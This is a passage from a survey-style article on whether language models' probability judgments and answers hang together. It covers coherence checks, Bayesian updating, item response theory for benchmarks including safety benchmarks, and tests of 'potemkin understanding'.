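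The narrow range of Brier scores probably reflects the subject as much as the models. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect to score about 0.205, and past returns contain little information that could improve that score. Models can still do worse by stating probabilities that don't fit together, which may partly explain why the rankings agree so well. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would have improved their accuracy.

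Andrews and Sarkar then connected the questions more closely. When they added 16 questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit rose by about 0.0024. Part of such a rise is automatic, because extra questions give the bettor more to bet on and can never reduce the largest sure profit. They therefore also compared question sets of equal size that linked the events either tightly or loosely. Profits were still higher on the tightly linked sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

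### The same forecast in different company

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time. Random variation therefore explains little of its incoherence. Averaging the repetitions helped only modestly, and the text around the question mattered far more.

The researchers added a note from the person asking for the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes increased incoherence, some by a factor of about ten. In one of the two worst, the writer mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This note came with every question, including questions about an event and its complement. If it pulled every answer towards 70%, it would have pushed those two probabilities towards a total of 140%, when they should add up to 100%. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so the error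 would be visible only when the two were compared.

Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company did so, and adding a news headline reduced coherence further. Giving the model a count of how often past returns fell into each range improved coherence, but telling it to do the counting itself and then apply its judgment reduced it.

Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. The model may have had a single view of the stock all along and failed to use it consistently in separate sessions. Or, because it could see every question, it may have picked four numbers on the spot and added them up, which requires only knowing the rules. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can reason coherently but weak evidence that it held one set of beliefs beforehand, which separate sessions test better.

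### Probabilities that depend on a hidden fact

A forecast often depends on something the forecaster hasn't been told. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses the law of total probability to test whether models handle this consistently. The law requires an event's probability to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is.

In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. A newspaper called the *Gazette* reports that the plant won't close, and the model must work out from the evidence whether the *Gazette* is careful. The correct answers are:

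| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Is the *Gazette* careful? | 0.258 |
| Is it careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the *Gazette* is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if it is careless? | 0.374 |
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |

The last number follows from the others: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and compared the model's answer to the last question with the value calculated from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

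A gap can arise because the answers change with the wording or because the model's judgments really conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some items in three wordings. If the gap changes sign between wordings, the answers are unstable and averaging them would help, but if the sign stays the same, the inconsistency is persistent.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
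|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

(The persistent part gives large gaps extra weight and comes from fewer items, so it can exceed the average gap.)

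Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, while Gemini's tend to persist. These estimates are rough, and GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are the only models for which the data rule out gaps that are entirely scatter. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

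The models had almost no trouble with items in the simpler families that stated every number, since these only require calculation. They also passed the simplest check, since their probabilities for the possible hidden situations typically added up to within 0.02 of one. Haiku and Gemini did worst when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and the forecast required several linked claims to be true. Their average gaps on those items were 0.80 and 0.64. Checking only that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite sum to one would have missed nearly all of this incoherence.

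### Incoherence with a pattern

Simple checks still find incoherence in some systems. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer trained it to be well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the things it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Each test item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce.

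When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities also added up to 1.14 on average. This doesn't contradict its developer's aim of calibration. Calibration is measured by comparing answers to one kind of question with outcomes across many cases, and it doesn't require answers to different questions about one case to agree.

For an ordinary language model, the result also depends on how the investigator obtains the probabilities. Li and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities of starting its answer with "yes" or "no", which is close to how Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure credence. Their total differed from one by 0.293. When the model instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, the difference was 0.122. A finding that a model is incoherent therefore applies to the method used to obtain its probabilities.

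Incoherent probabilities can be highly predictable, as when a respondent starts with coherent probabilities but moves each one a fifth of the way towards 0.5 before stating it.

| | Starting probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Rain or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Cold without rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |

By the rules of probability, the probability of rain plus the probability of cold should equal the probability of "rain and cold" plus the probability of "rain or cold". The stated probabilities satisfy this, with 0.92 on each side, because the distortions cancel. The probability of rain plus the probability of "cold without rain" should equal the probability of "rain or cold", but the stated probabilities give 0.76 for the sum and 0.66 for "rain or cold". An observer who had worked out the rule behind the distortions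 could predict every stated probability exactly and recover the coherent probabilities behind them.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that probabilities stated by GPT-4 and three other models of its time roughly satisfied identities with equal numbers of terms on both sides, and generally violated the others by more as the imbalance grew. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people. Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory that people judge an event's probability by mentally sampling a few cases and blending the result with a prior expectation, which pulls their answers towards the middle.

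Potash found less of a pattern in newer models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be too high compared with its other answers, and Gemini's tended to be too low. But most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, so no single correction would remove it.

### Do beliefs change coherently?

A model's probabilities can fit together at any one moment and still change incoherently when it sees new evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, its probability for a claim after seeing evidence should follow from its probability beforehand and how strongly it expects that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure how far models depart from this in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some ways of presenting evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. Earlier, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent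 with Bayes' Theorem?* found that among models with only their initial training on text, the larger and more capable ones came closer to the theorem.

Chen and colleagues found that the rules of thumb often led to better performance on tasks than exact Bayesian updating did, and they conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in places. Suppose, for example, that a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease and says that a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. After a positive test, Bayes' theorem gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, but the model says 70%. That conflicts with its own figures, but if the test's real false positive rate is 5%, the right answer is about 82%, and 70% is closer to it than 43% is. The model's answer could reflect information about positive tests that its stated false positive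 rate leaves out, as we would expect of a fragmented belief, though a lucky error would look the same.

A model's probabilities can also change without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. At each step they recorded the probability of every option. They tested whether these probabilities formed a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one.

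Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it then answers A, its probability for A rises to 0.7, and if it gives another answer, the probability falls to 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so the sequence is a martingale so far. If the two values were 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be 0.68. The model would then have no good reason to give 0.6 now, because its next probability will average 0.68 even though it gets no new information about the question.

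Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access immediately. This is hard to accept because, on one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time in the long sequences of answers. If the settled probabilities are the model's real beliefs, it knows much less than its first answers suggest. It seems more likely that the model was partly copying its earlier answers, which would also make the sequence stable. Kim and colleagues themselves propose such a feedback loop.

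Reducing the drift did not consistently improve calibration. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%, but it raised the calibration error of the sequences on the same questions from 0.127 to 0.197. Training the model to keep its early and late probabilities consistent, and then also supplying the five answers, cut the error to 0.067.

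### Coherence and accuracy

A forecaster can be coherent and still be as wrong as possible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can build a Dutch book against this person, although betting on almost any other outcome would be very profitable. Coherence checks can therefore establish a minimum for a forecaster's error but not a maximum.

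A coherent model can be less accurate than an incoherent one, even though Joyce argued that accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to be coherent. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) extends his result to a broad class of scoring rules, those on which forecasters expect their best score by stating their honest probabilities. It shows that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. But other coherent forecasts can score worse than the incoherent one. For example, a model that gives 0.2 to "Lyon is the capital of France" and 0.9 to its denial is incoherent, but its squared errors add up to 0.05, compared with 1.96 for a coherent model that gives 0.99 and 0.01.

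Whether coherent models are more accurate is therefore an empirical question. Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on models from 2024. On questions from prediction markets, the check most closely related to accuracy tested whether the probability of two events both happening equaled the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the same questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where forecasters that violated it more were somewhat more accurate.

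General ability probably explains some of the positive correlations, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.55 with accuracy on the market questions. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass some of the checks, such as those for negation and paraphrase, by answering 50% to every question.

Comparing items within a single model avoids the problem of general ability. In each of the seven models Potash tested, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which route to trust. When Gemini's two figures were far apart, the one implied by its other answers was usually closer to the truth, whereas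 for Haiku the direct answer was usually closer.

Forcing a model to be coherent may do little for its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between statements and their denials, or between paraphrases. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made more progress by looking at the reasons behind each forecast. Starting with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, they generated questions related to each original question and compared several ways of reconciling the answers.

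| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a coherent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy least, and one of them reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts, without trying to make them coherent, produced much of the improvement. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model without the forecaster's reasoning, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but correcting it well requires evidence about which answer to change, and the probabilities alone provide little of that evidence.

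## How does item response theory predict answers from other answers?

Item response theory (IRT) relies on how other respondents answered the same questions, whereas the checks so far compare a model's answers with rules of logic or probability that an investigator knows in advance. In IRT, an investigator gives a test to many respondents, marks each answer right or wrong, and estimates how able each respondent is and how hard each question is. The investigator then uses those estimates to predict how a respondent will do on questions it hasn't answered yet. Psychologists developed IRT for testing people, but in the studies below the respondents are language models. Each question is called an "item", as is usual in psychometrics.

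### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a respondent gets an item right:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The respondent's ability is θ. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. A respondent whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if the discrimination is 0.5, 82% if it is 1.5, and 95% if it is 3.

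Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Researchers usually set the group's average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 therefore means average for that group, not a lack of knowledge. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, add that "ability" here means performance on one kind of benchmark under one testing procedure, not general intelligence.

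To see how one answer predicts another, suppose half the models in a group have an ability of 1 and half have an ability of −1, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The stronger models then get each item right 82% of the time, and the weaker ones 18%.

| What an observer knows about a model | Chance that it is strong | Chance that it gets the next item right |
|---|---|---|
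| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| It got one item right | 82% | 70% |
| It got two items right | 95% | 79% |
| It is strong | 100% | 82% |

An observer in the last row already knows the test-taker's ability, so seeing more answers doesn't help predict the next one. A right answer helps only because it is evidence of ability. IRT assumes that, on every test, answers are independent once we know the latent variable, which here is ability. This assumption, called local independence, lets an investigator calculate the probability of a whole set of answers for a given ability by multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers.

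A language model usually answers each item in a fresh conversation, so it can't remember the others, but this doesn't guarantee local independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the assumption is not about memory between items. If two items depend on the same obscure fact, a model that lacks the fact will probably miss both, whatever its general ability.

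In practice abilities vary continuously, and the investigator estimates a model's ability as the value that makes its answers most probable. Takayama and Shimizu show that at this value the model's expected total score equals its observed total, when each right answer is weighted by the item's discrimination. If all the items discriminate equally, only the number of right answers matters.

### Missing the easy items

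Two models with the same number of right answers can have very different patterns of answers. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable one respondent's pattern is under a fitted IRT model. One of the most popular is l_z, which psychometricians introduced in 1985. It starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability. Because of local independence, this is a sum over the items:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

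Here X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the probability of a right answer at the respondent's ability. Longer tests give lower values of l, so we need to compare it with what we would expect. On average X equals P, which gives:

E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

We also need to know how much l normally varies. An item contributes ln P if the answer is right and ln(1 − P) if it is wrong. The two values differ by ln(P/(1 − P)), so the variance of the contribution is P(1 − P) times the square of that difference. Local independence lets us add these variances:

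Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P/(1 − P))]²

The statistic is the gap between the actual and expected values, in standard deviations:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

Suppose we know from a model's answers to other items that its ability is 0, and it takes a test of three items, each with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Item | Difficulty | P | ln P (if right) | ln(1 − P) (if wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.818 | −0.201 | −1.701 |
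| Medium | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.182 | −1.701 | −0.201 |

The expected value of l is −1.643. The easy and hard items each add 0.336 to the variance and the medium item adds nothing, so the standard deviation is √0.671, or 0.819. If the model misses only the hard item, l is −1.096 and l_z is about 0.67. If it misses only the easy item, l is −4.096 and l_z is about −2.99. Both patterns have two right answers, but the first is 20 times as probable as the second.

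If we estimated the model's ability from these three answers alone, we would get about 0.62 for either pattern, because the items discriminate equally. We can tell the two patterns apart using person-fit, but not using the ability estimate.

On long tests, l_z approximately follows a bell curve if we know the true ability. Three items are too few for this. A bell curve would put the chance of a value as low as −2.99 at about 0.14%, but a model with an ability of 0 would miss the easy item and get the hard one right 3.3% of the time. Even on long tests, l_z varies less than the bell curve implies when the investigator estimates the ability from the same answers, a known result that Sinharay (2026) derives in a new way in *Simplicity Above Elegance*. An investigator who ignores this will flag too few unusual patterns. A corrected version of the statistic divides by the smaller standard deviation.

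A low l_z doesn't show that a model's beliefs are incoherent, because an item counts as easy if most of the other models get it right. A model that had learned mainly from specialist medical journals might know about rare diseases but miss questions about first aid. Its pattern of answers would look improbable even if its beliefs were coherent.

### Seventy-one models take a medical test

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, used the two-parameter model in their system, MEDIRT, to study medical knowledge. They gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 on each of 11 topics from the US medical licensing exam. They dropped any question whose results were inconsistent with those for the rest of its topic, which left 645. Then they fitted a separate IRT model to each topic.

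They estimated the properties of the items from 57 of the models and tested predictions on the other 14. For each of those 14, they estimated ability from 80% of the items and predicted the answers to the remaining 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they kept all 1,100 items.

An observer could achieve some of this success without any information about the model being predicted, by guessing "right" on items that most other models got right. Luo, Wu and colleagues give no such baseline, so we can't tell how much the model's other answers helped.

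Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Scores* that their predictions substantially beat simple baselines. They gave 41 models mathematics problems and estimated 35 abilities for each model, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, their method assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct 80% to 89% of the time on unseen items from the same benchmark. When predicting across benchmarks, it did so 77% to 86% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

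Luo, Wu and colleagues also compared models whose scores fell as items got harder with models that didn't follow this pattern. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, got 73.1% of the easiest items right, and its score fell steadily to 2.6% on the hardest. A version of CodeLlama 7B specialised for programming got 9.6% of easy items right but 13.7% of medium ones. Strong models also differed in this way. GPT-5's score fell steadily with difficulty, while Codex Mini got 88.5% of the easiest items right and 98.1% of the next easiest group.

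They suggest that a model whose errors don't follow difficulty may be responding to the familiar surface form of a question, but they leave the cause open. The pattern could also come from how they measured it. They counted a model as insensitive to difficulty if its score rose at all from one level to the next, and some of the rises they list are below one percentage point, which could easily be chance. They also marked an answer wrong if it didn't follow the required format, so a model could lose credit for an easy item it knew.

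Guessing can similarly complicate person-fit. Among weak models, the most improbable patterns tended to include several right answers to very hard items. Luo, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of brittleness, but lucky guesses could also produce it. The two-parameter model gives a weak respondent almost no chance on a very hard item, whereas someone guessing at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. A three-parameter model accounts for guessing by adding a minimum probability, c, of a right answer: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

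### One ability or several?

The two-parameter model assumes that one ability explains all the answers on a test. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may be more reasonable for language models than for people, because language models all began by learning to predict internet text, and their skill at this may largely determine how well they do everything else.

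Tests of general capability give the idea some support. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' results on ten benchmarks using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2023 study of 29 models found three factors, and a 2024 study found two, one that affected every benchmark and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

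A single factor fits safety benchmarks much less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A "right" answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that looks harmful, or telling the truth. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%.

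Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A model's answers on one benchmark therefore helped predict its answers on the other, even though the relationship was negative. Different statistical criteria supported either two or three factors, so they are confident only that there are at least two.

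Within a single benchmark, a few answers predicted the total score well. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, ranked models in nearly the same order as the full test. Person-fit analysis flagged most runs in which a model behaved differently on part of a test. It missed most runs in which the model's behaviour shifted uniformly across the whole test, because the answers then looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

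*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that this kind of factor analysis derives the factors from the data and interprets them afterwards, so the data can't count against them. One remedy is to decide in advance which items belong together and test whether that grouping improves predictions.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) hid a fifth of the answers that 81 models gave to 398 HarmBench items. HarmBench's designers divided its items into direct requests for something harmful, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared predictions of the hidden answers based on one ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each type of item. The best version with one ability performed as well as a forecaster who always gave the actual result a probability of 72%. With three abilities,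 the figure was 77%.

Copyright items differed most clearly from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it, as well as on willingness to refuse. Even after Stewart and colleagues removed those items, two abilities predicted the remaining answers slightly better than one.

They also looked for items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability performed differently, and found 13. When they instead matched models on ability for the relevant type of item, only one remained. Some of the apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from combining several abilities into one score. The cause is uncertain, though, because the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on a narrower ability can also hide real differences.

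### Links that ability doesn't explain

Local independence can fail even on a test of one subject. An investigator can check for this by subtracting each predicted probability from the actual result (1 or 0) and testing whether the remainders for two items are correlated across models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports this check for several benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the average correlation was 0.004, and only 1% of item pairs had an adjusted correlation above 0.20.

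We learn little from the average, because positive and negative correlations cancel out. The 1% is more informative, and in a test of 1,000 items it would be about 5,000 pairs. A benchmark's results don't show why those pairs are linked, but shared templates and overlapping topics are likely reasons.

Another reason is that models favour particular answers. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They extended IRT by placing every model and item on a map. A model's chance of getting an item right still depends on its ability and the item's difficulty, but it also falls as the distance between the model and the item increases. The same models therefore do unexpectedly well on items that are close together.

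One task asks whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. Its items formed two separate groups on the map, one of the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and one of the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". A model that leans towards "yes" will do better than expected on the "Yes" items and worse on the "No" items, so its answers remain related after we account for ability. The same tendency can make a model look consistent on the logical checks.

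Much of the effect depended on how the investigators collected the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models, the grouping was stronger when they compared the probabilities of option labels, such as "A" and "B", than when they compared those of the options' full text. Two models differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761, but removing the estimated effect of favouring particular answers moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings.

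Takayama and Shimizu found that the scoring method can also change estimated ability. They estimated the abilities of 22 models in two ways, once from the probability each model assigned to the correct option and once from whether its chosen answer was correct. The second method tended to give higher estimates. For example, a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 averages 60% under the first method but scores 100% under the second.

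### When an item changes

IRT also assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone who takes the test. Translated items can test this, because the same models can answer the same item in several languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven.

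Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues adjusted for this by using the items whose difficulty rank varied least as a common reference. They then checked whether each remaining item was still easier or harder than in English. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items still differed in difficulty. For these items, the typical difference was large enough to change a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of such items on the knowledge test, at 69%.

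Discrimination was even less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means items have the same order in every language and 0 means no agreement, the mathematics items scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models may vary less.

Some items may shift in difficulty between languages because translators changed their meaning or made them ambiguous. But a model might also have learned a fact from English text and be unable to use it when answering in Swahili, as we would expect if its beliefs were fragmented by language. The shift alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, so checking the translations of the affected items would be a sensible first step.

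*The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead gives each model a separate ability in each language and assumes that an item's difficulty is the same across languages. The difficulty then cancels out when we compare a model's performance on one item in two languages, leaving only the difference in ability. This calculation is reliable only if the difficulties of individual items don't shift between languages, and many did in Dhar and colleagues' study.

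Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items that stronger models were more likely to "miss". They fitted 114 models' answers to each item twice, once assuming that a sufficiently able model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. They flagged the item if the second assumption fitted better. A panel of strong models, whose judgments GPT-5.4 combined, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal. In one of the wrong keys, the answer marked as better stated that women in Japan are expected to lead business meetings.

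"Ability" in these studies therefore means a tendency to agree with the key. The statistics alone can't show whether a key is wrong or stronger models are more likely to make a mistake on that question, and using other strong models as judges only partly solves the problem. Agreement with wrong keys can also be a sign that a model learned from data that overlapped with the benchmark. Land and Bikel suggest this as a possible explanation for one model, trained to score other models' responses, that agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models.

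### A shared ability is not a shared belief

IRT describes how models in a population differ. This helps predict their scores, but we learn little from it about what any one model believes, partly because marking an answer right or wrong usually discards its content. If one model thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney and another thinks it is Melbourne, both get a zero.

Models with the same ability can also succeed on different items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were indistinguishable on a 40-item test for all eight benchmarks. The median pair still disagreed on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement was noise, since models' results differed from their own earlier results on about 3% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another. But every pair of models in the study, matched or not, disagreed on at least 284 items.

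A deeper difficulty is that answers can predict each other without depending on each other. Suppose half the models in a group learned from a medical textbook and half did not. The first half know that the pancreas makes insulin and that the aorta carries blood away from the heart, and the second half know neither. Across the group, each answer predicts the other perfectly. A single factor explains both, and we could reasonably call it medical ability. But if someone persuaded one of the models that the liver makes insulin, it should change its answer about which organ to examine in a diabetic patient and keep its answer about the aorta, which doesn't depend on what it believes about insulin.

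Answers correlate across models because the models learned them together, like the packages of ideas that Converse described. A factor that distinguishes models from one another does not necessarily organise the answers of any one model. The same caution applies when researchers look for personality traits by giving questionnaires to many models.

IRT's assumption of local independence also fits poorly with the study of beliefs. Under this assumption, once we know a model's ability, its answer about insulin doesn't help predict its answer about diabetes. Someone studying beliefs expects it to help, because both answers should depend on what the model thinks the pancreas does. Such a researcher should therefore look for the links between items that exam designers try to remove, after ruling out shared wording and a preference for certain answers as explanations.

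One way to find them is to apply the same equation to a single model's answers about many cases, where θ measures how strongly the model believes something about each case.

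## Do a model's answers hang together as a person's do?

An exam can be short because we can infer a lot about a person's other answers from a few. If a student can explain what a triangle is, we don't usually check whether she can point to one. Researchers often give language models tests designed for people, from school exams to personality questionnaires, and draw the same kinds of conclusions from the results. These conclusions are reliable only if a model's answers are related to one another as a person's are.

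### Keystone questions

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can infer from a person's correct answers that they understand a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each produces a pattern of errors. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding would answer correctly.

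An interpretation of a concept is a rule that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a set of questions that only the correct interpretation, out of all those people actually hold, gets entirely right. It is as small as such a set can be. Suppose people interpret "haiku" in one of the first three ways below, and a model interprets it in the fourth.

| Interpretation | Is a 5–7–5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5–8–5 poem? | Is a 5–7–6 poem? |
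|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three-line poem counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first two lines matter (the model) | Yes | No | Yes |

The question about the 5–8–5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only people who understand haikus answer no. The model also answers no, but gets the 5–7–6 poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A keystone chosen for people is a reliable test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

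Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that correctly define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, then recognised that they didn't.

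The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues used a "potemkin rate" to measure how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so they doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean random answering.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
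| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

When Mancoridis and colleagues sought more evidence of understanding by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

It is less clear that people would do better. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of errors that seem inhuman, but they give no human scores on the same tasks, and some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, containing a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Many people who could define the term would probably get this wrong. The difficulty also depended heavily on the subject, as two of the models failed every production task in game theory, while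 Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none in psychology.

A model could also fail a test on definitions because it already knows what they ought to say. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot faulty definitions. One described spare components that stay inactive until a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in a primary component. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models tested accepted a faulty definition that at least one other model rejected. The paper suggests that models with broad knowledge fill in what is missing.

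### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that defines a concept correctly but misuses it may have a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, or it may have conflicting ideas. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to tell these apart with an incoherence score. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its answers one at a time and asked whether each was an example of the concept. The score is twice the share of cases in which the two responses conflicted, so 0 means no conflict and 1 is the score expected from random answering.

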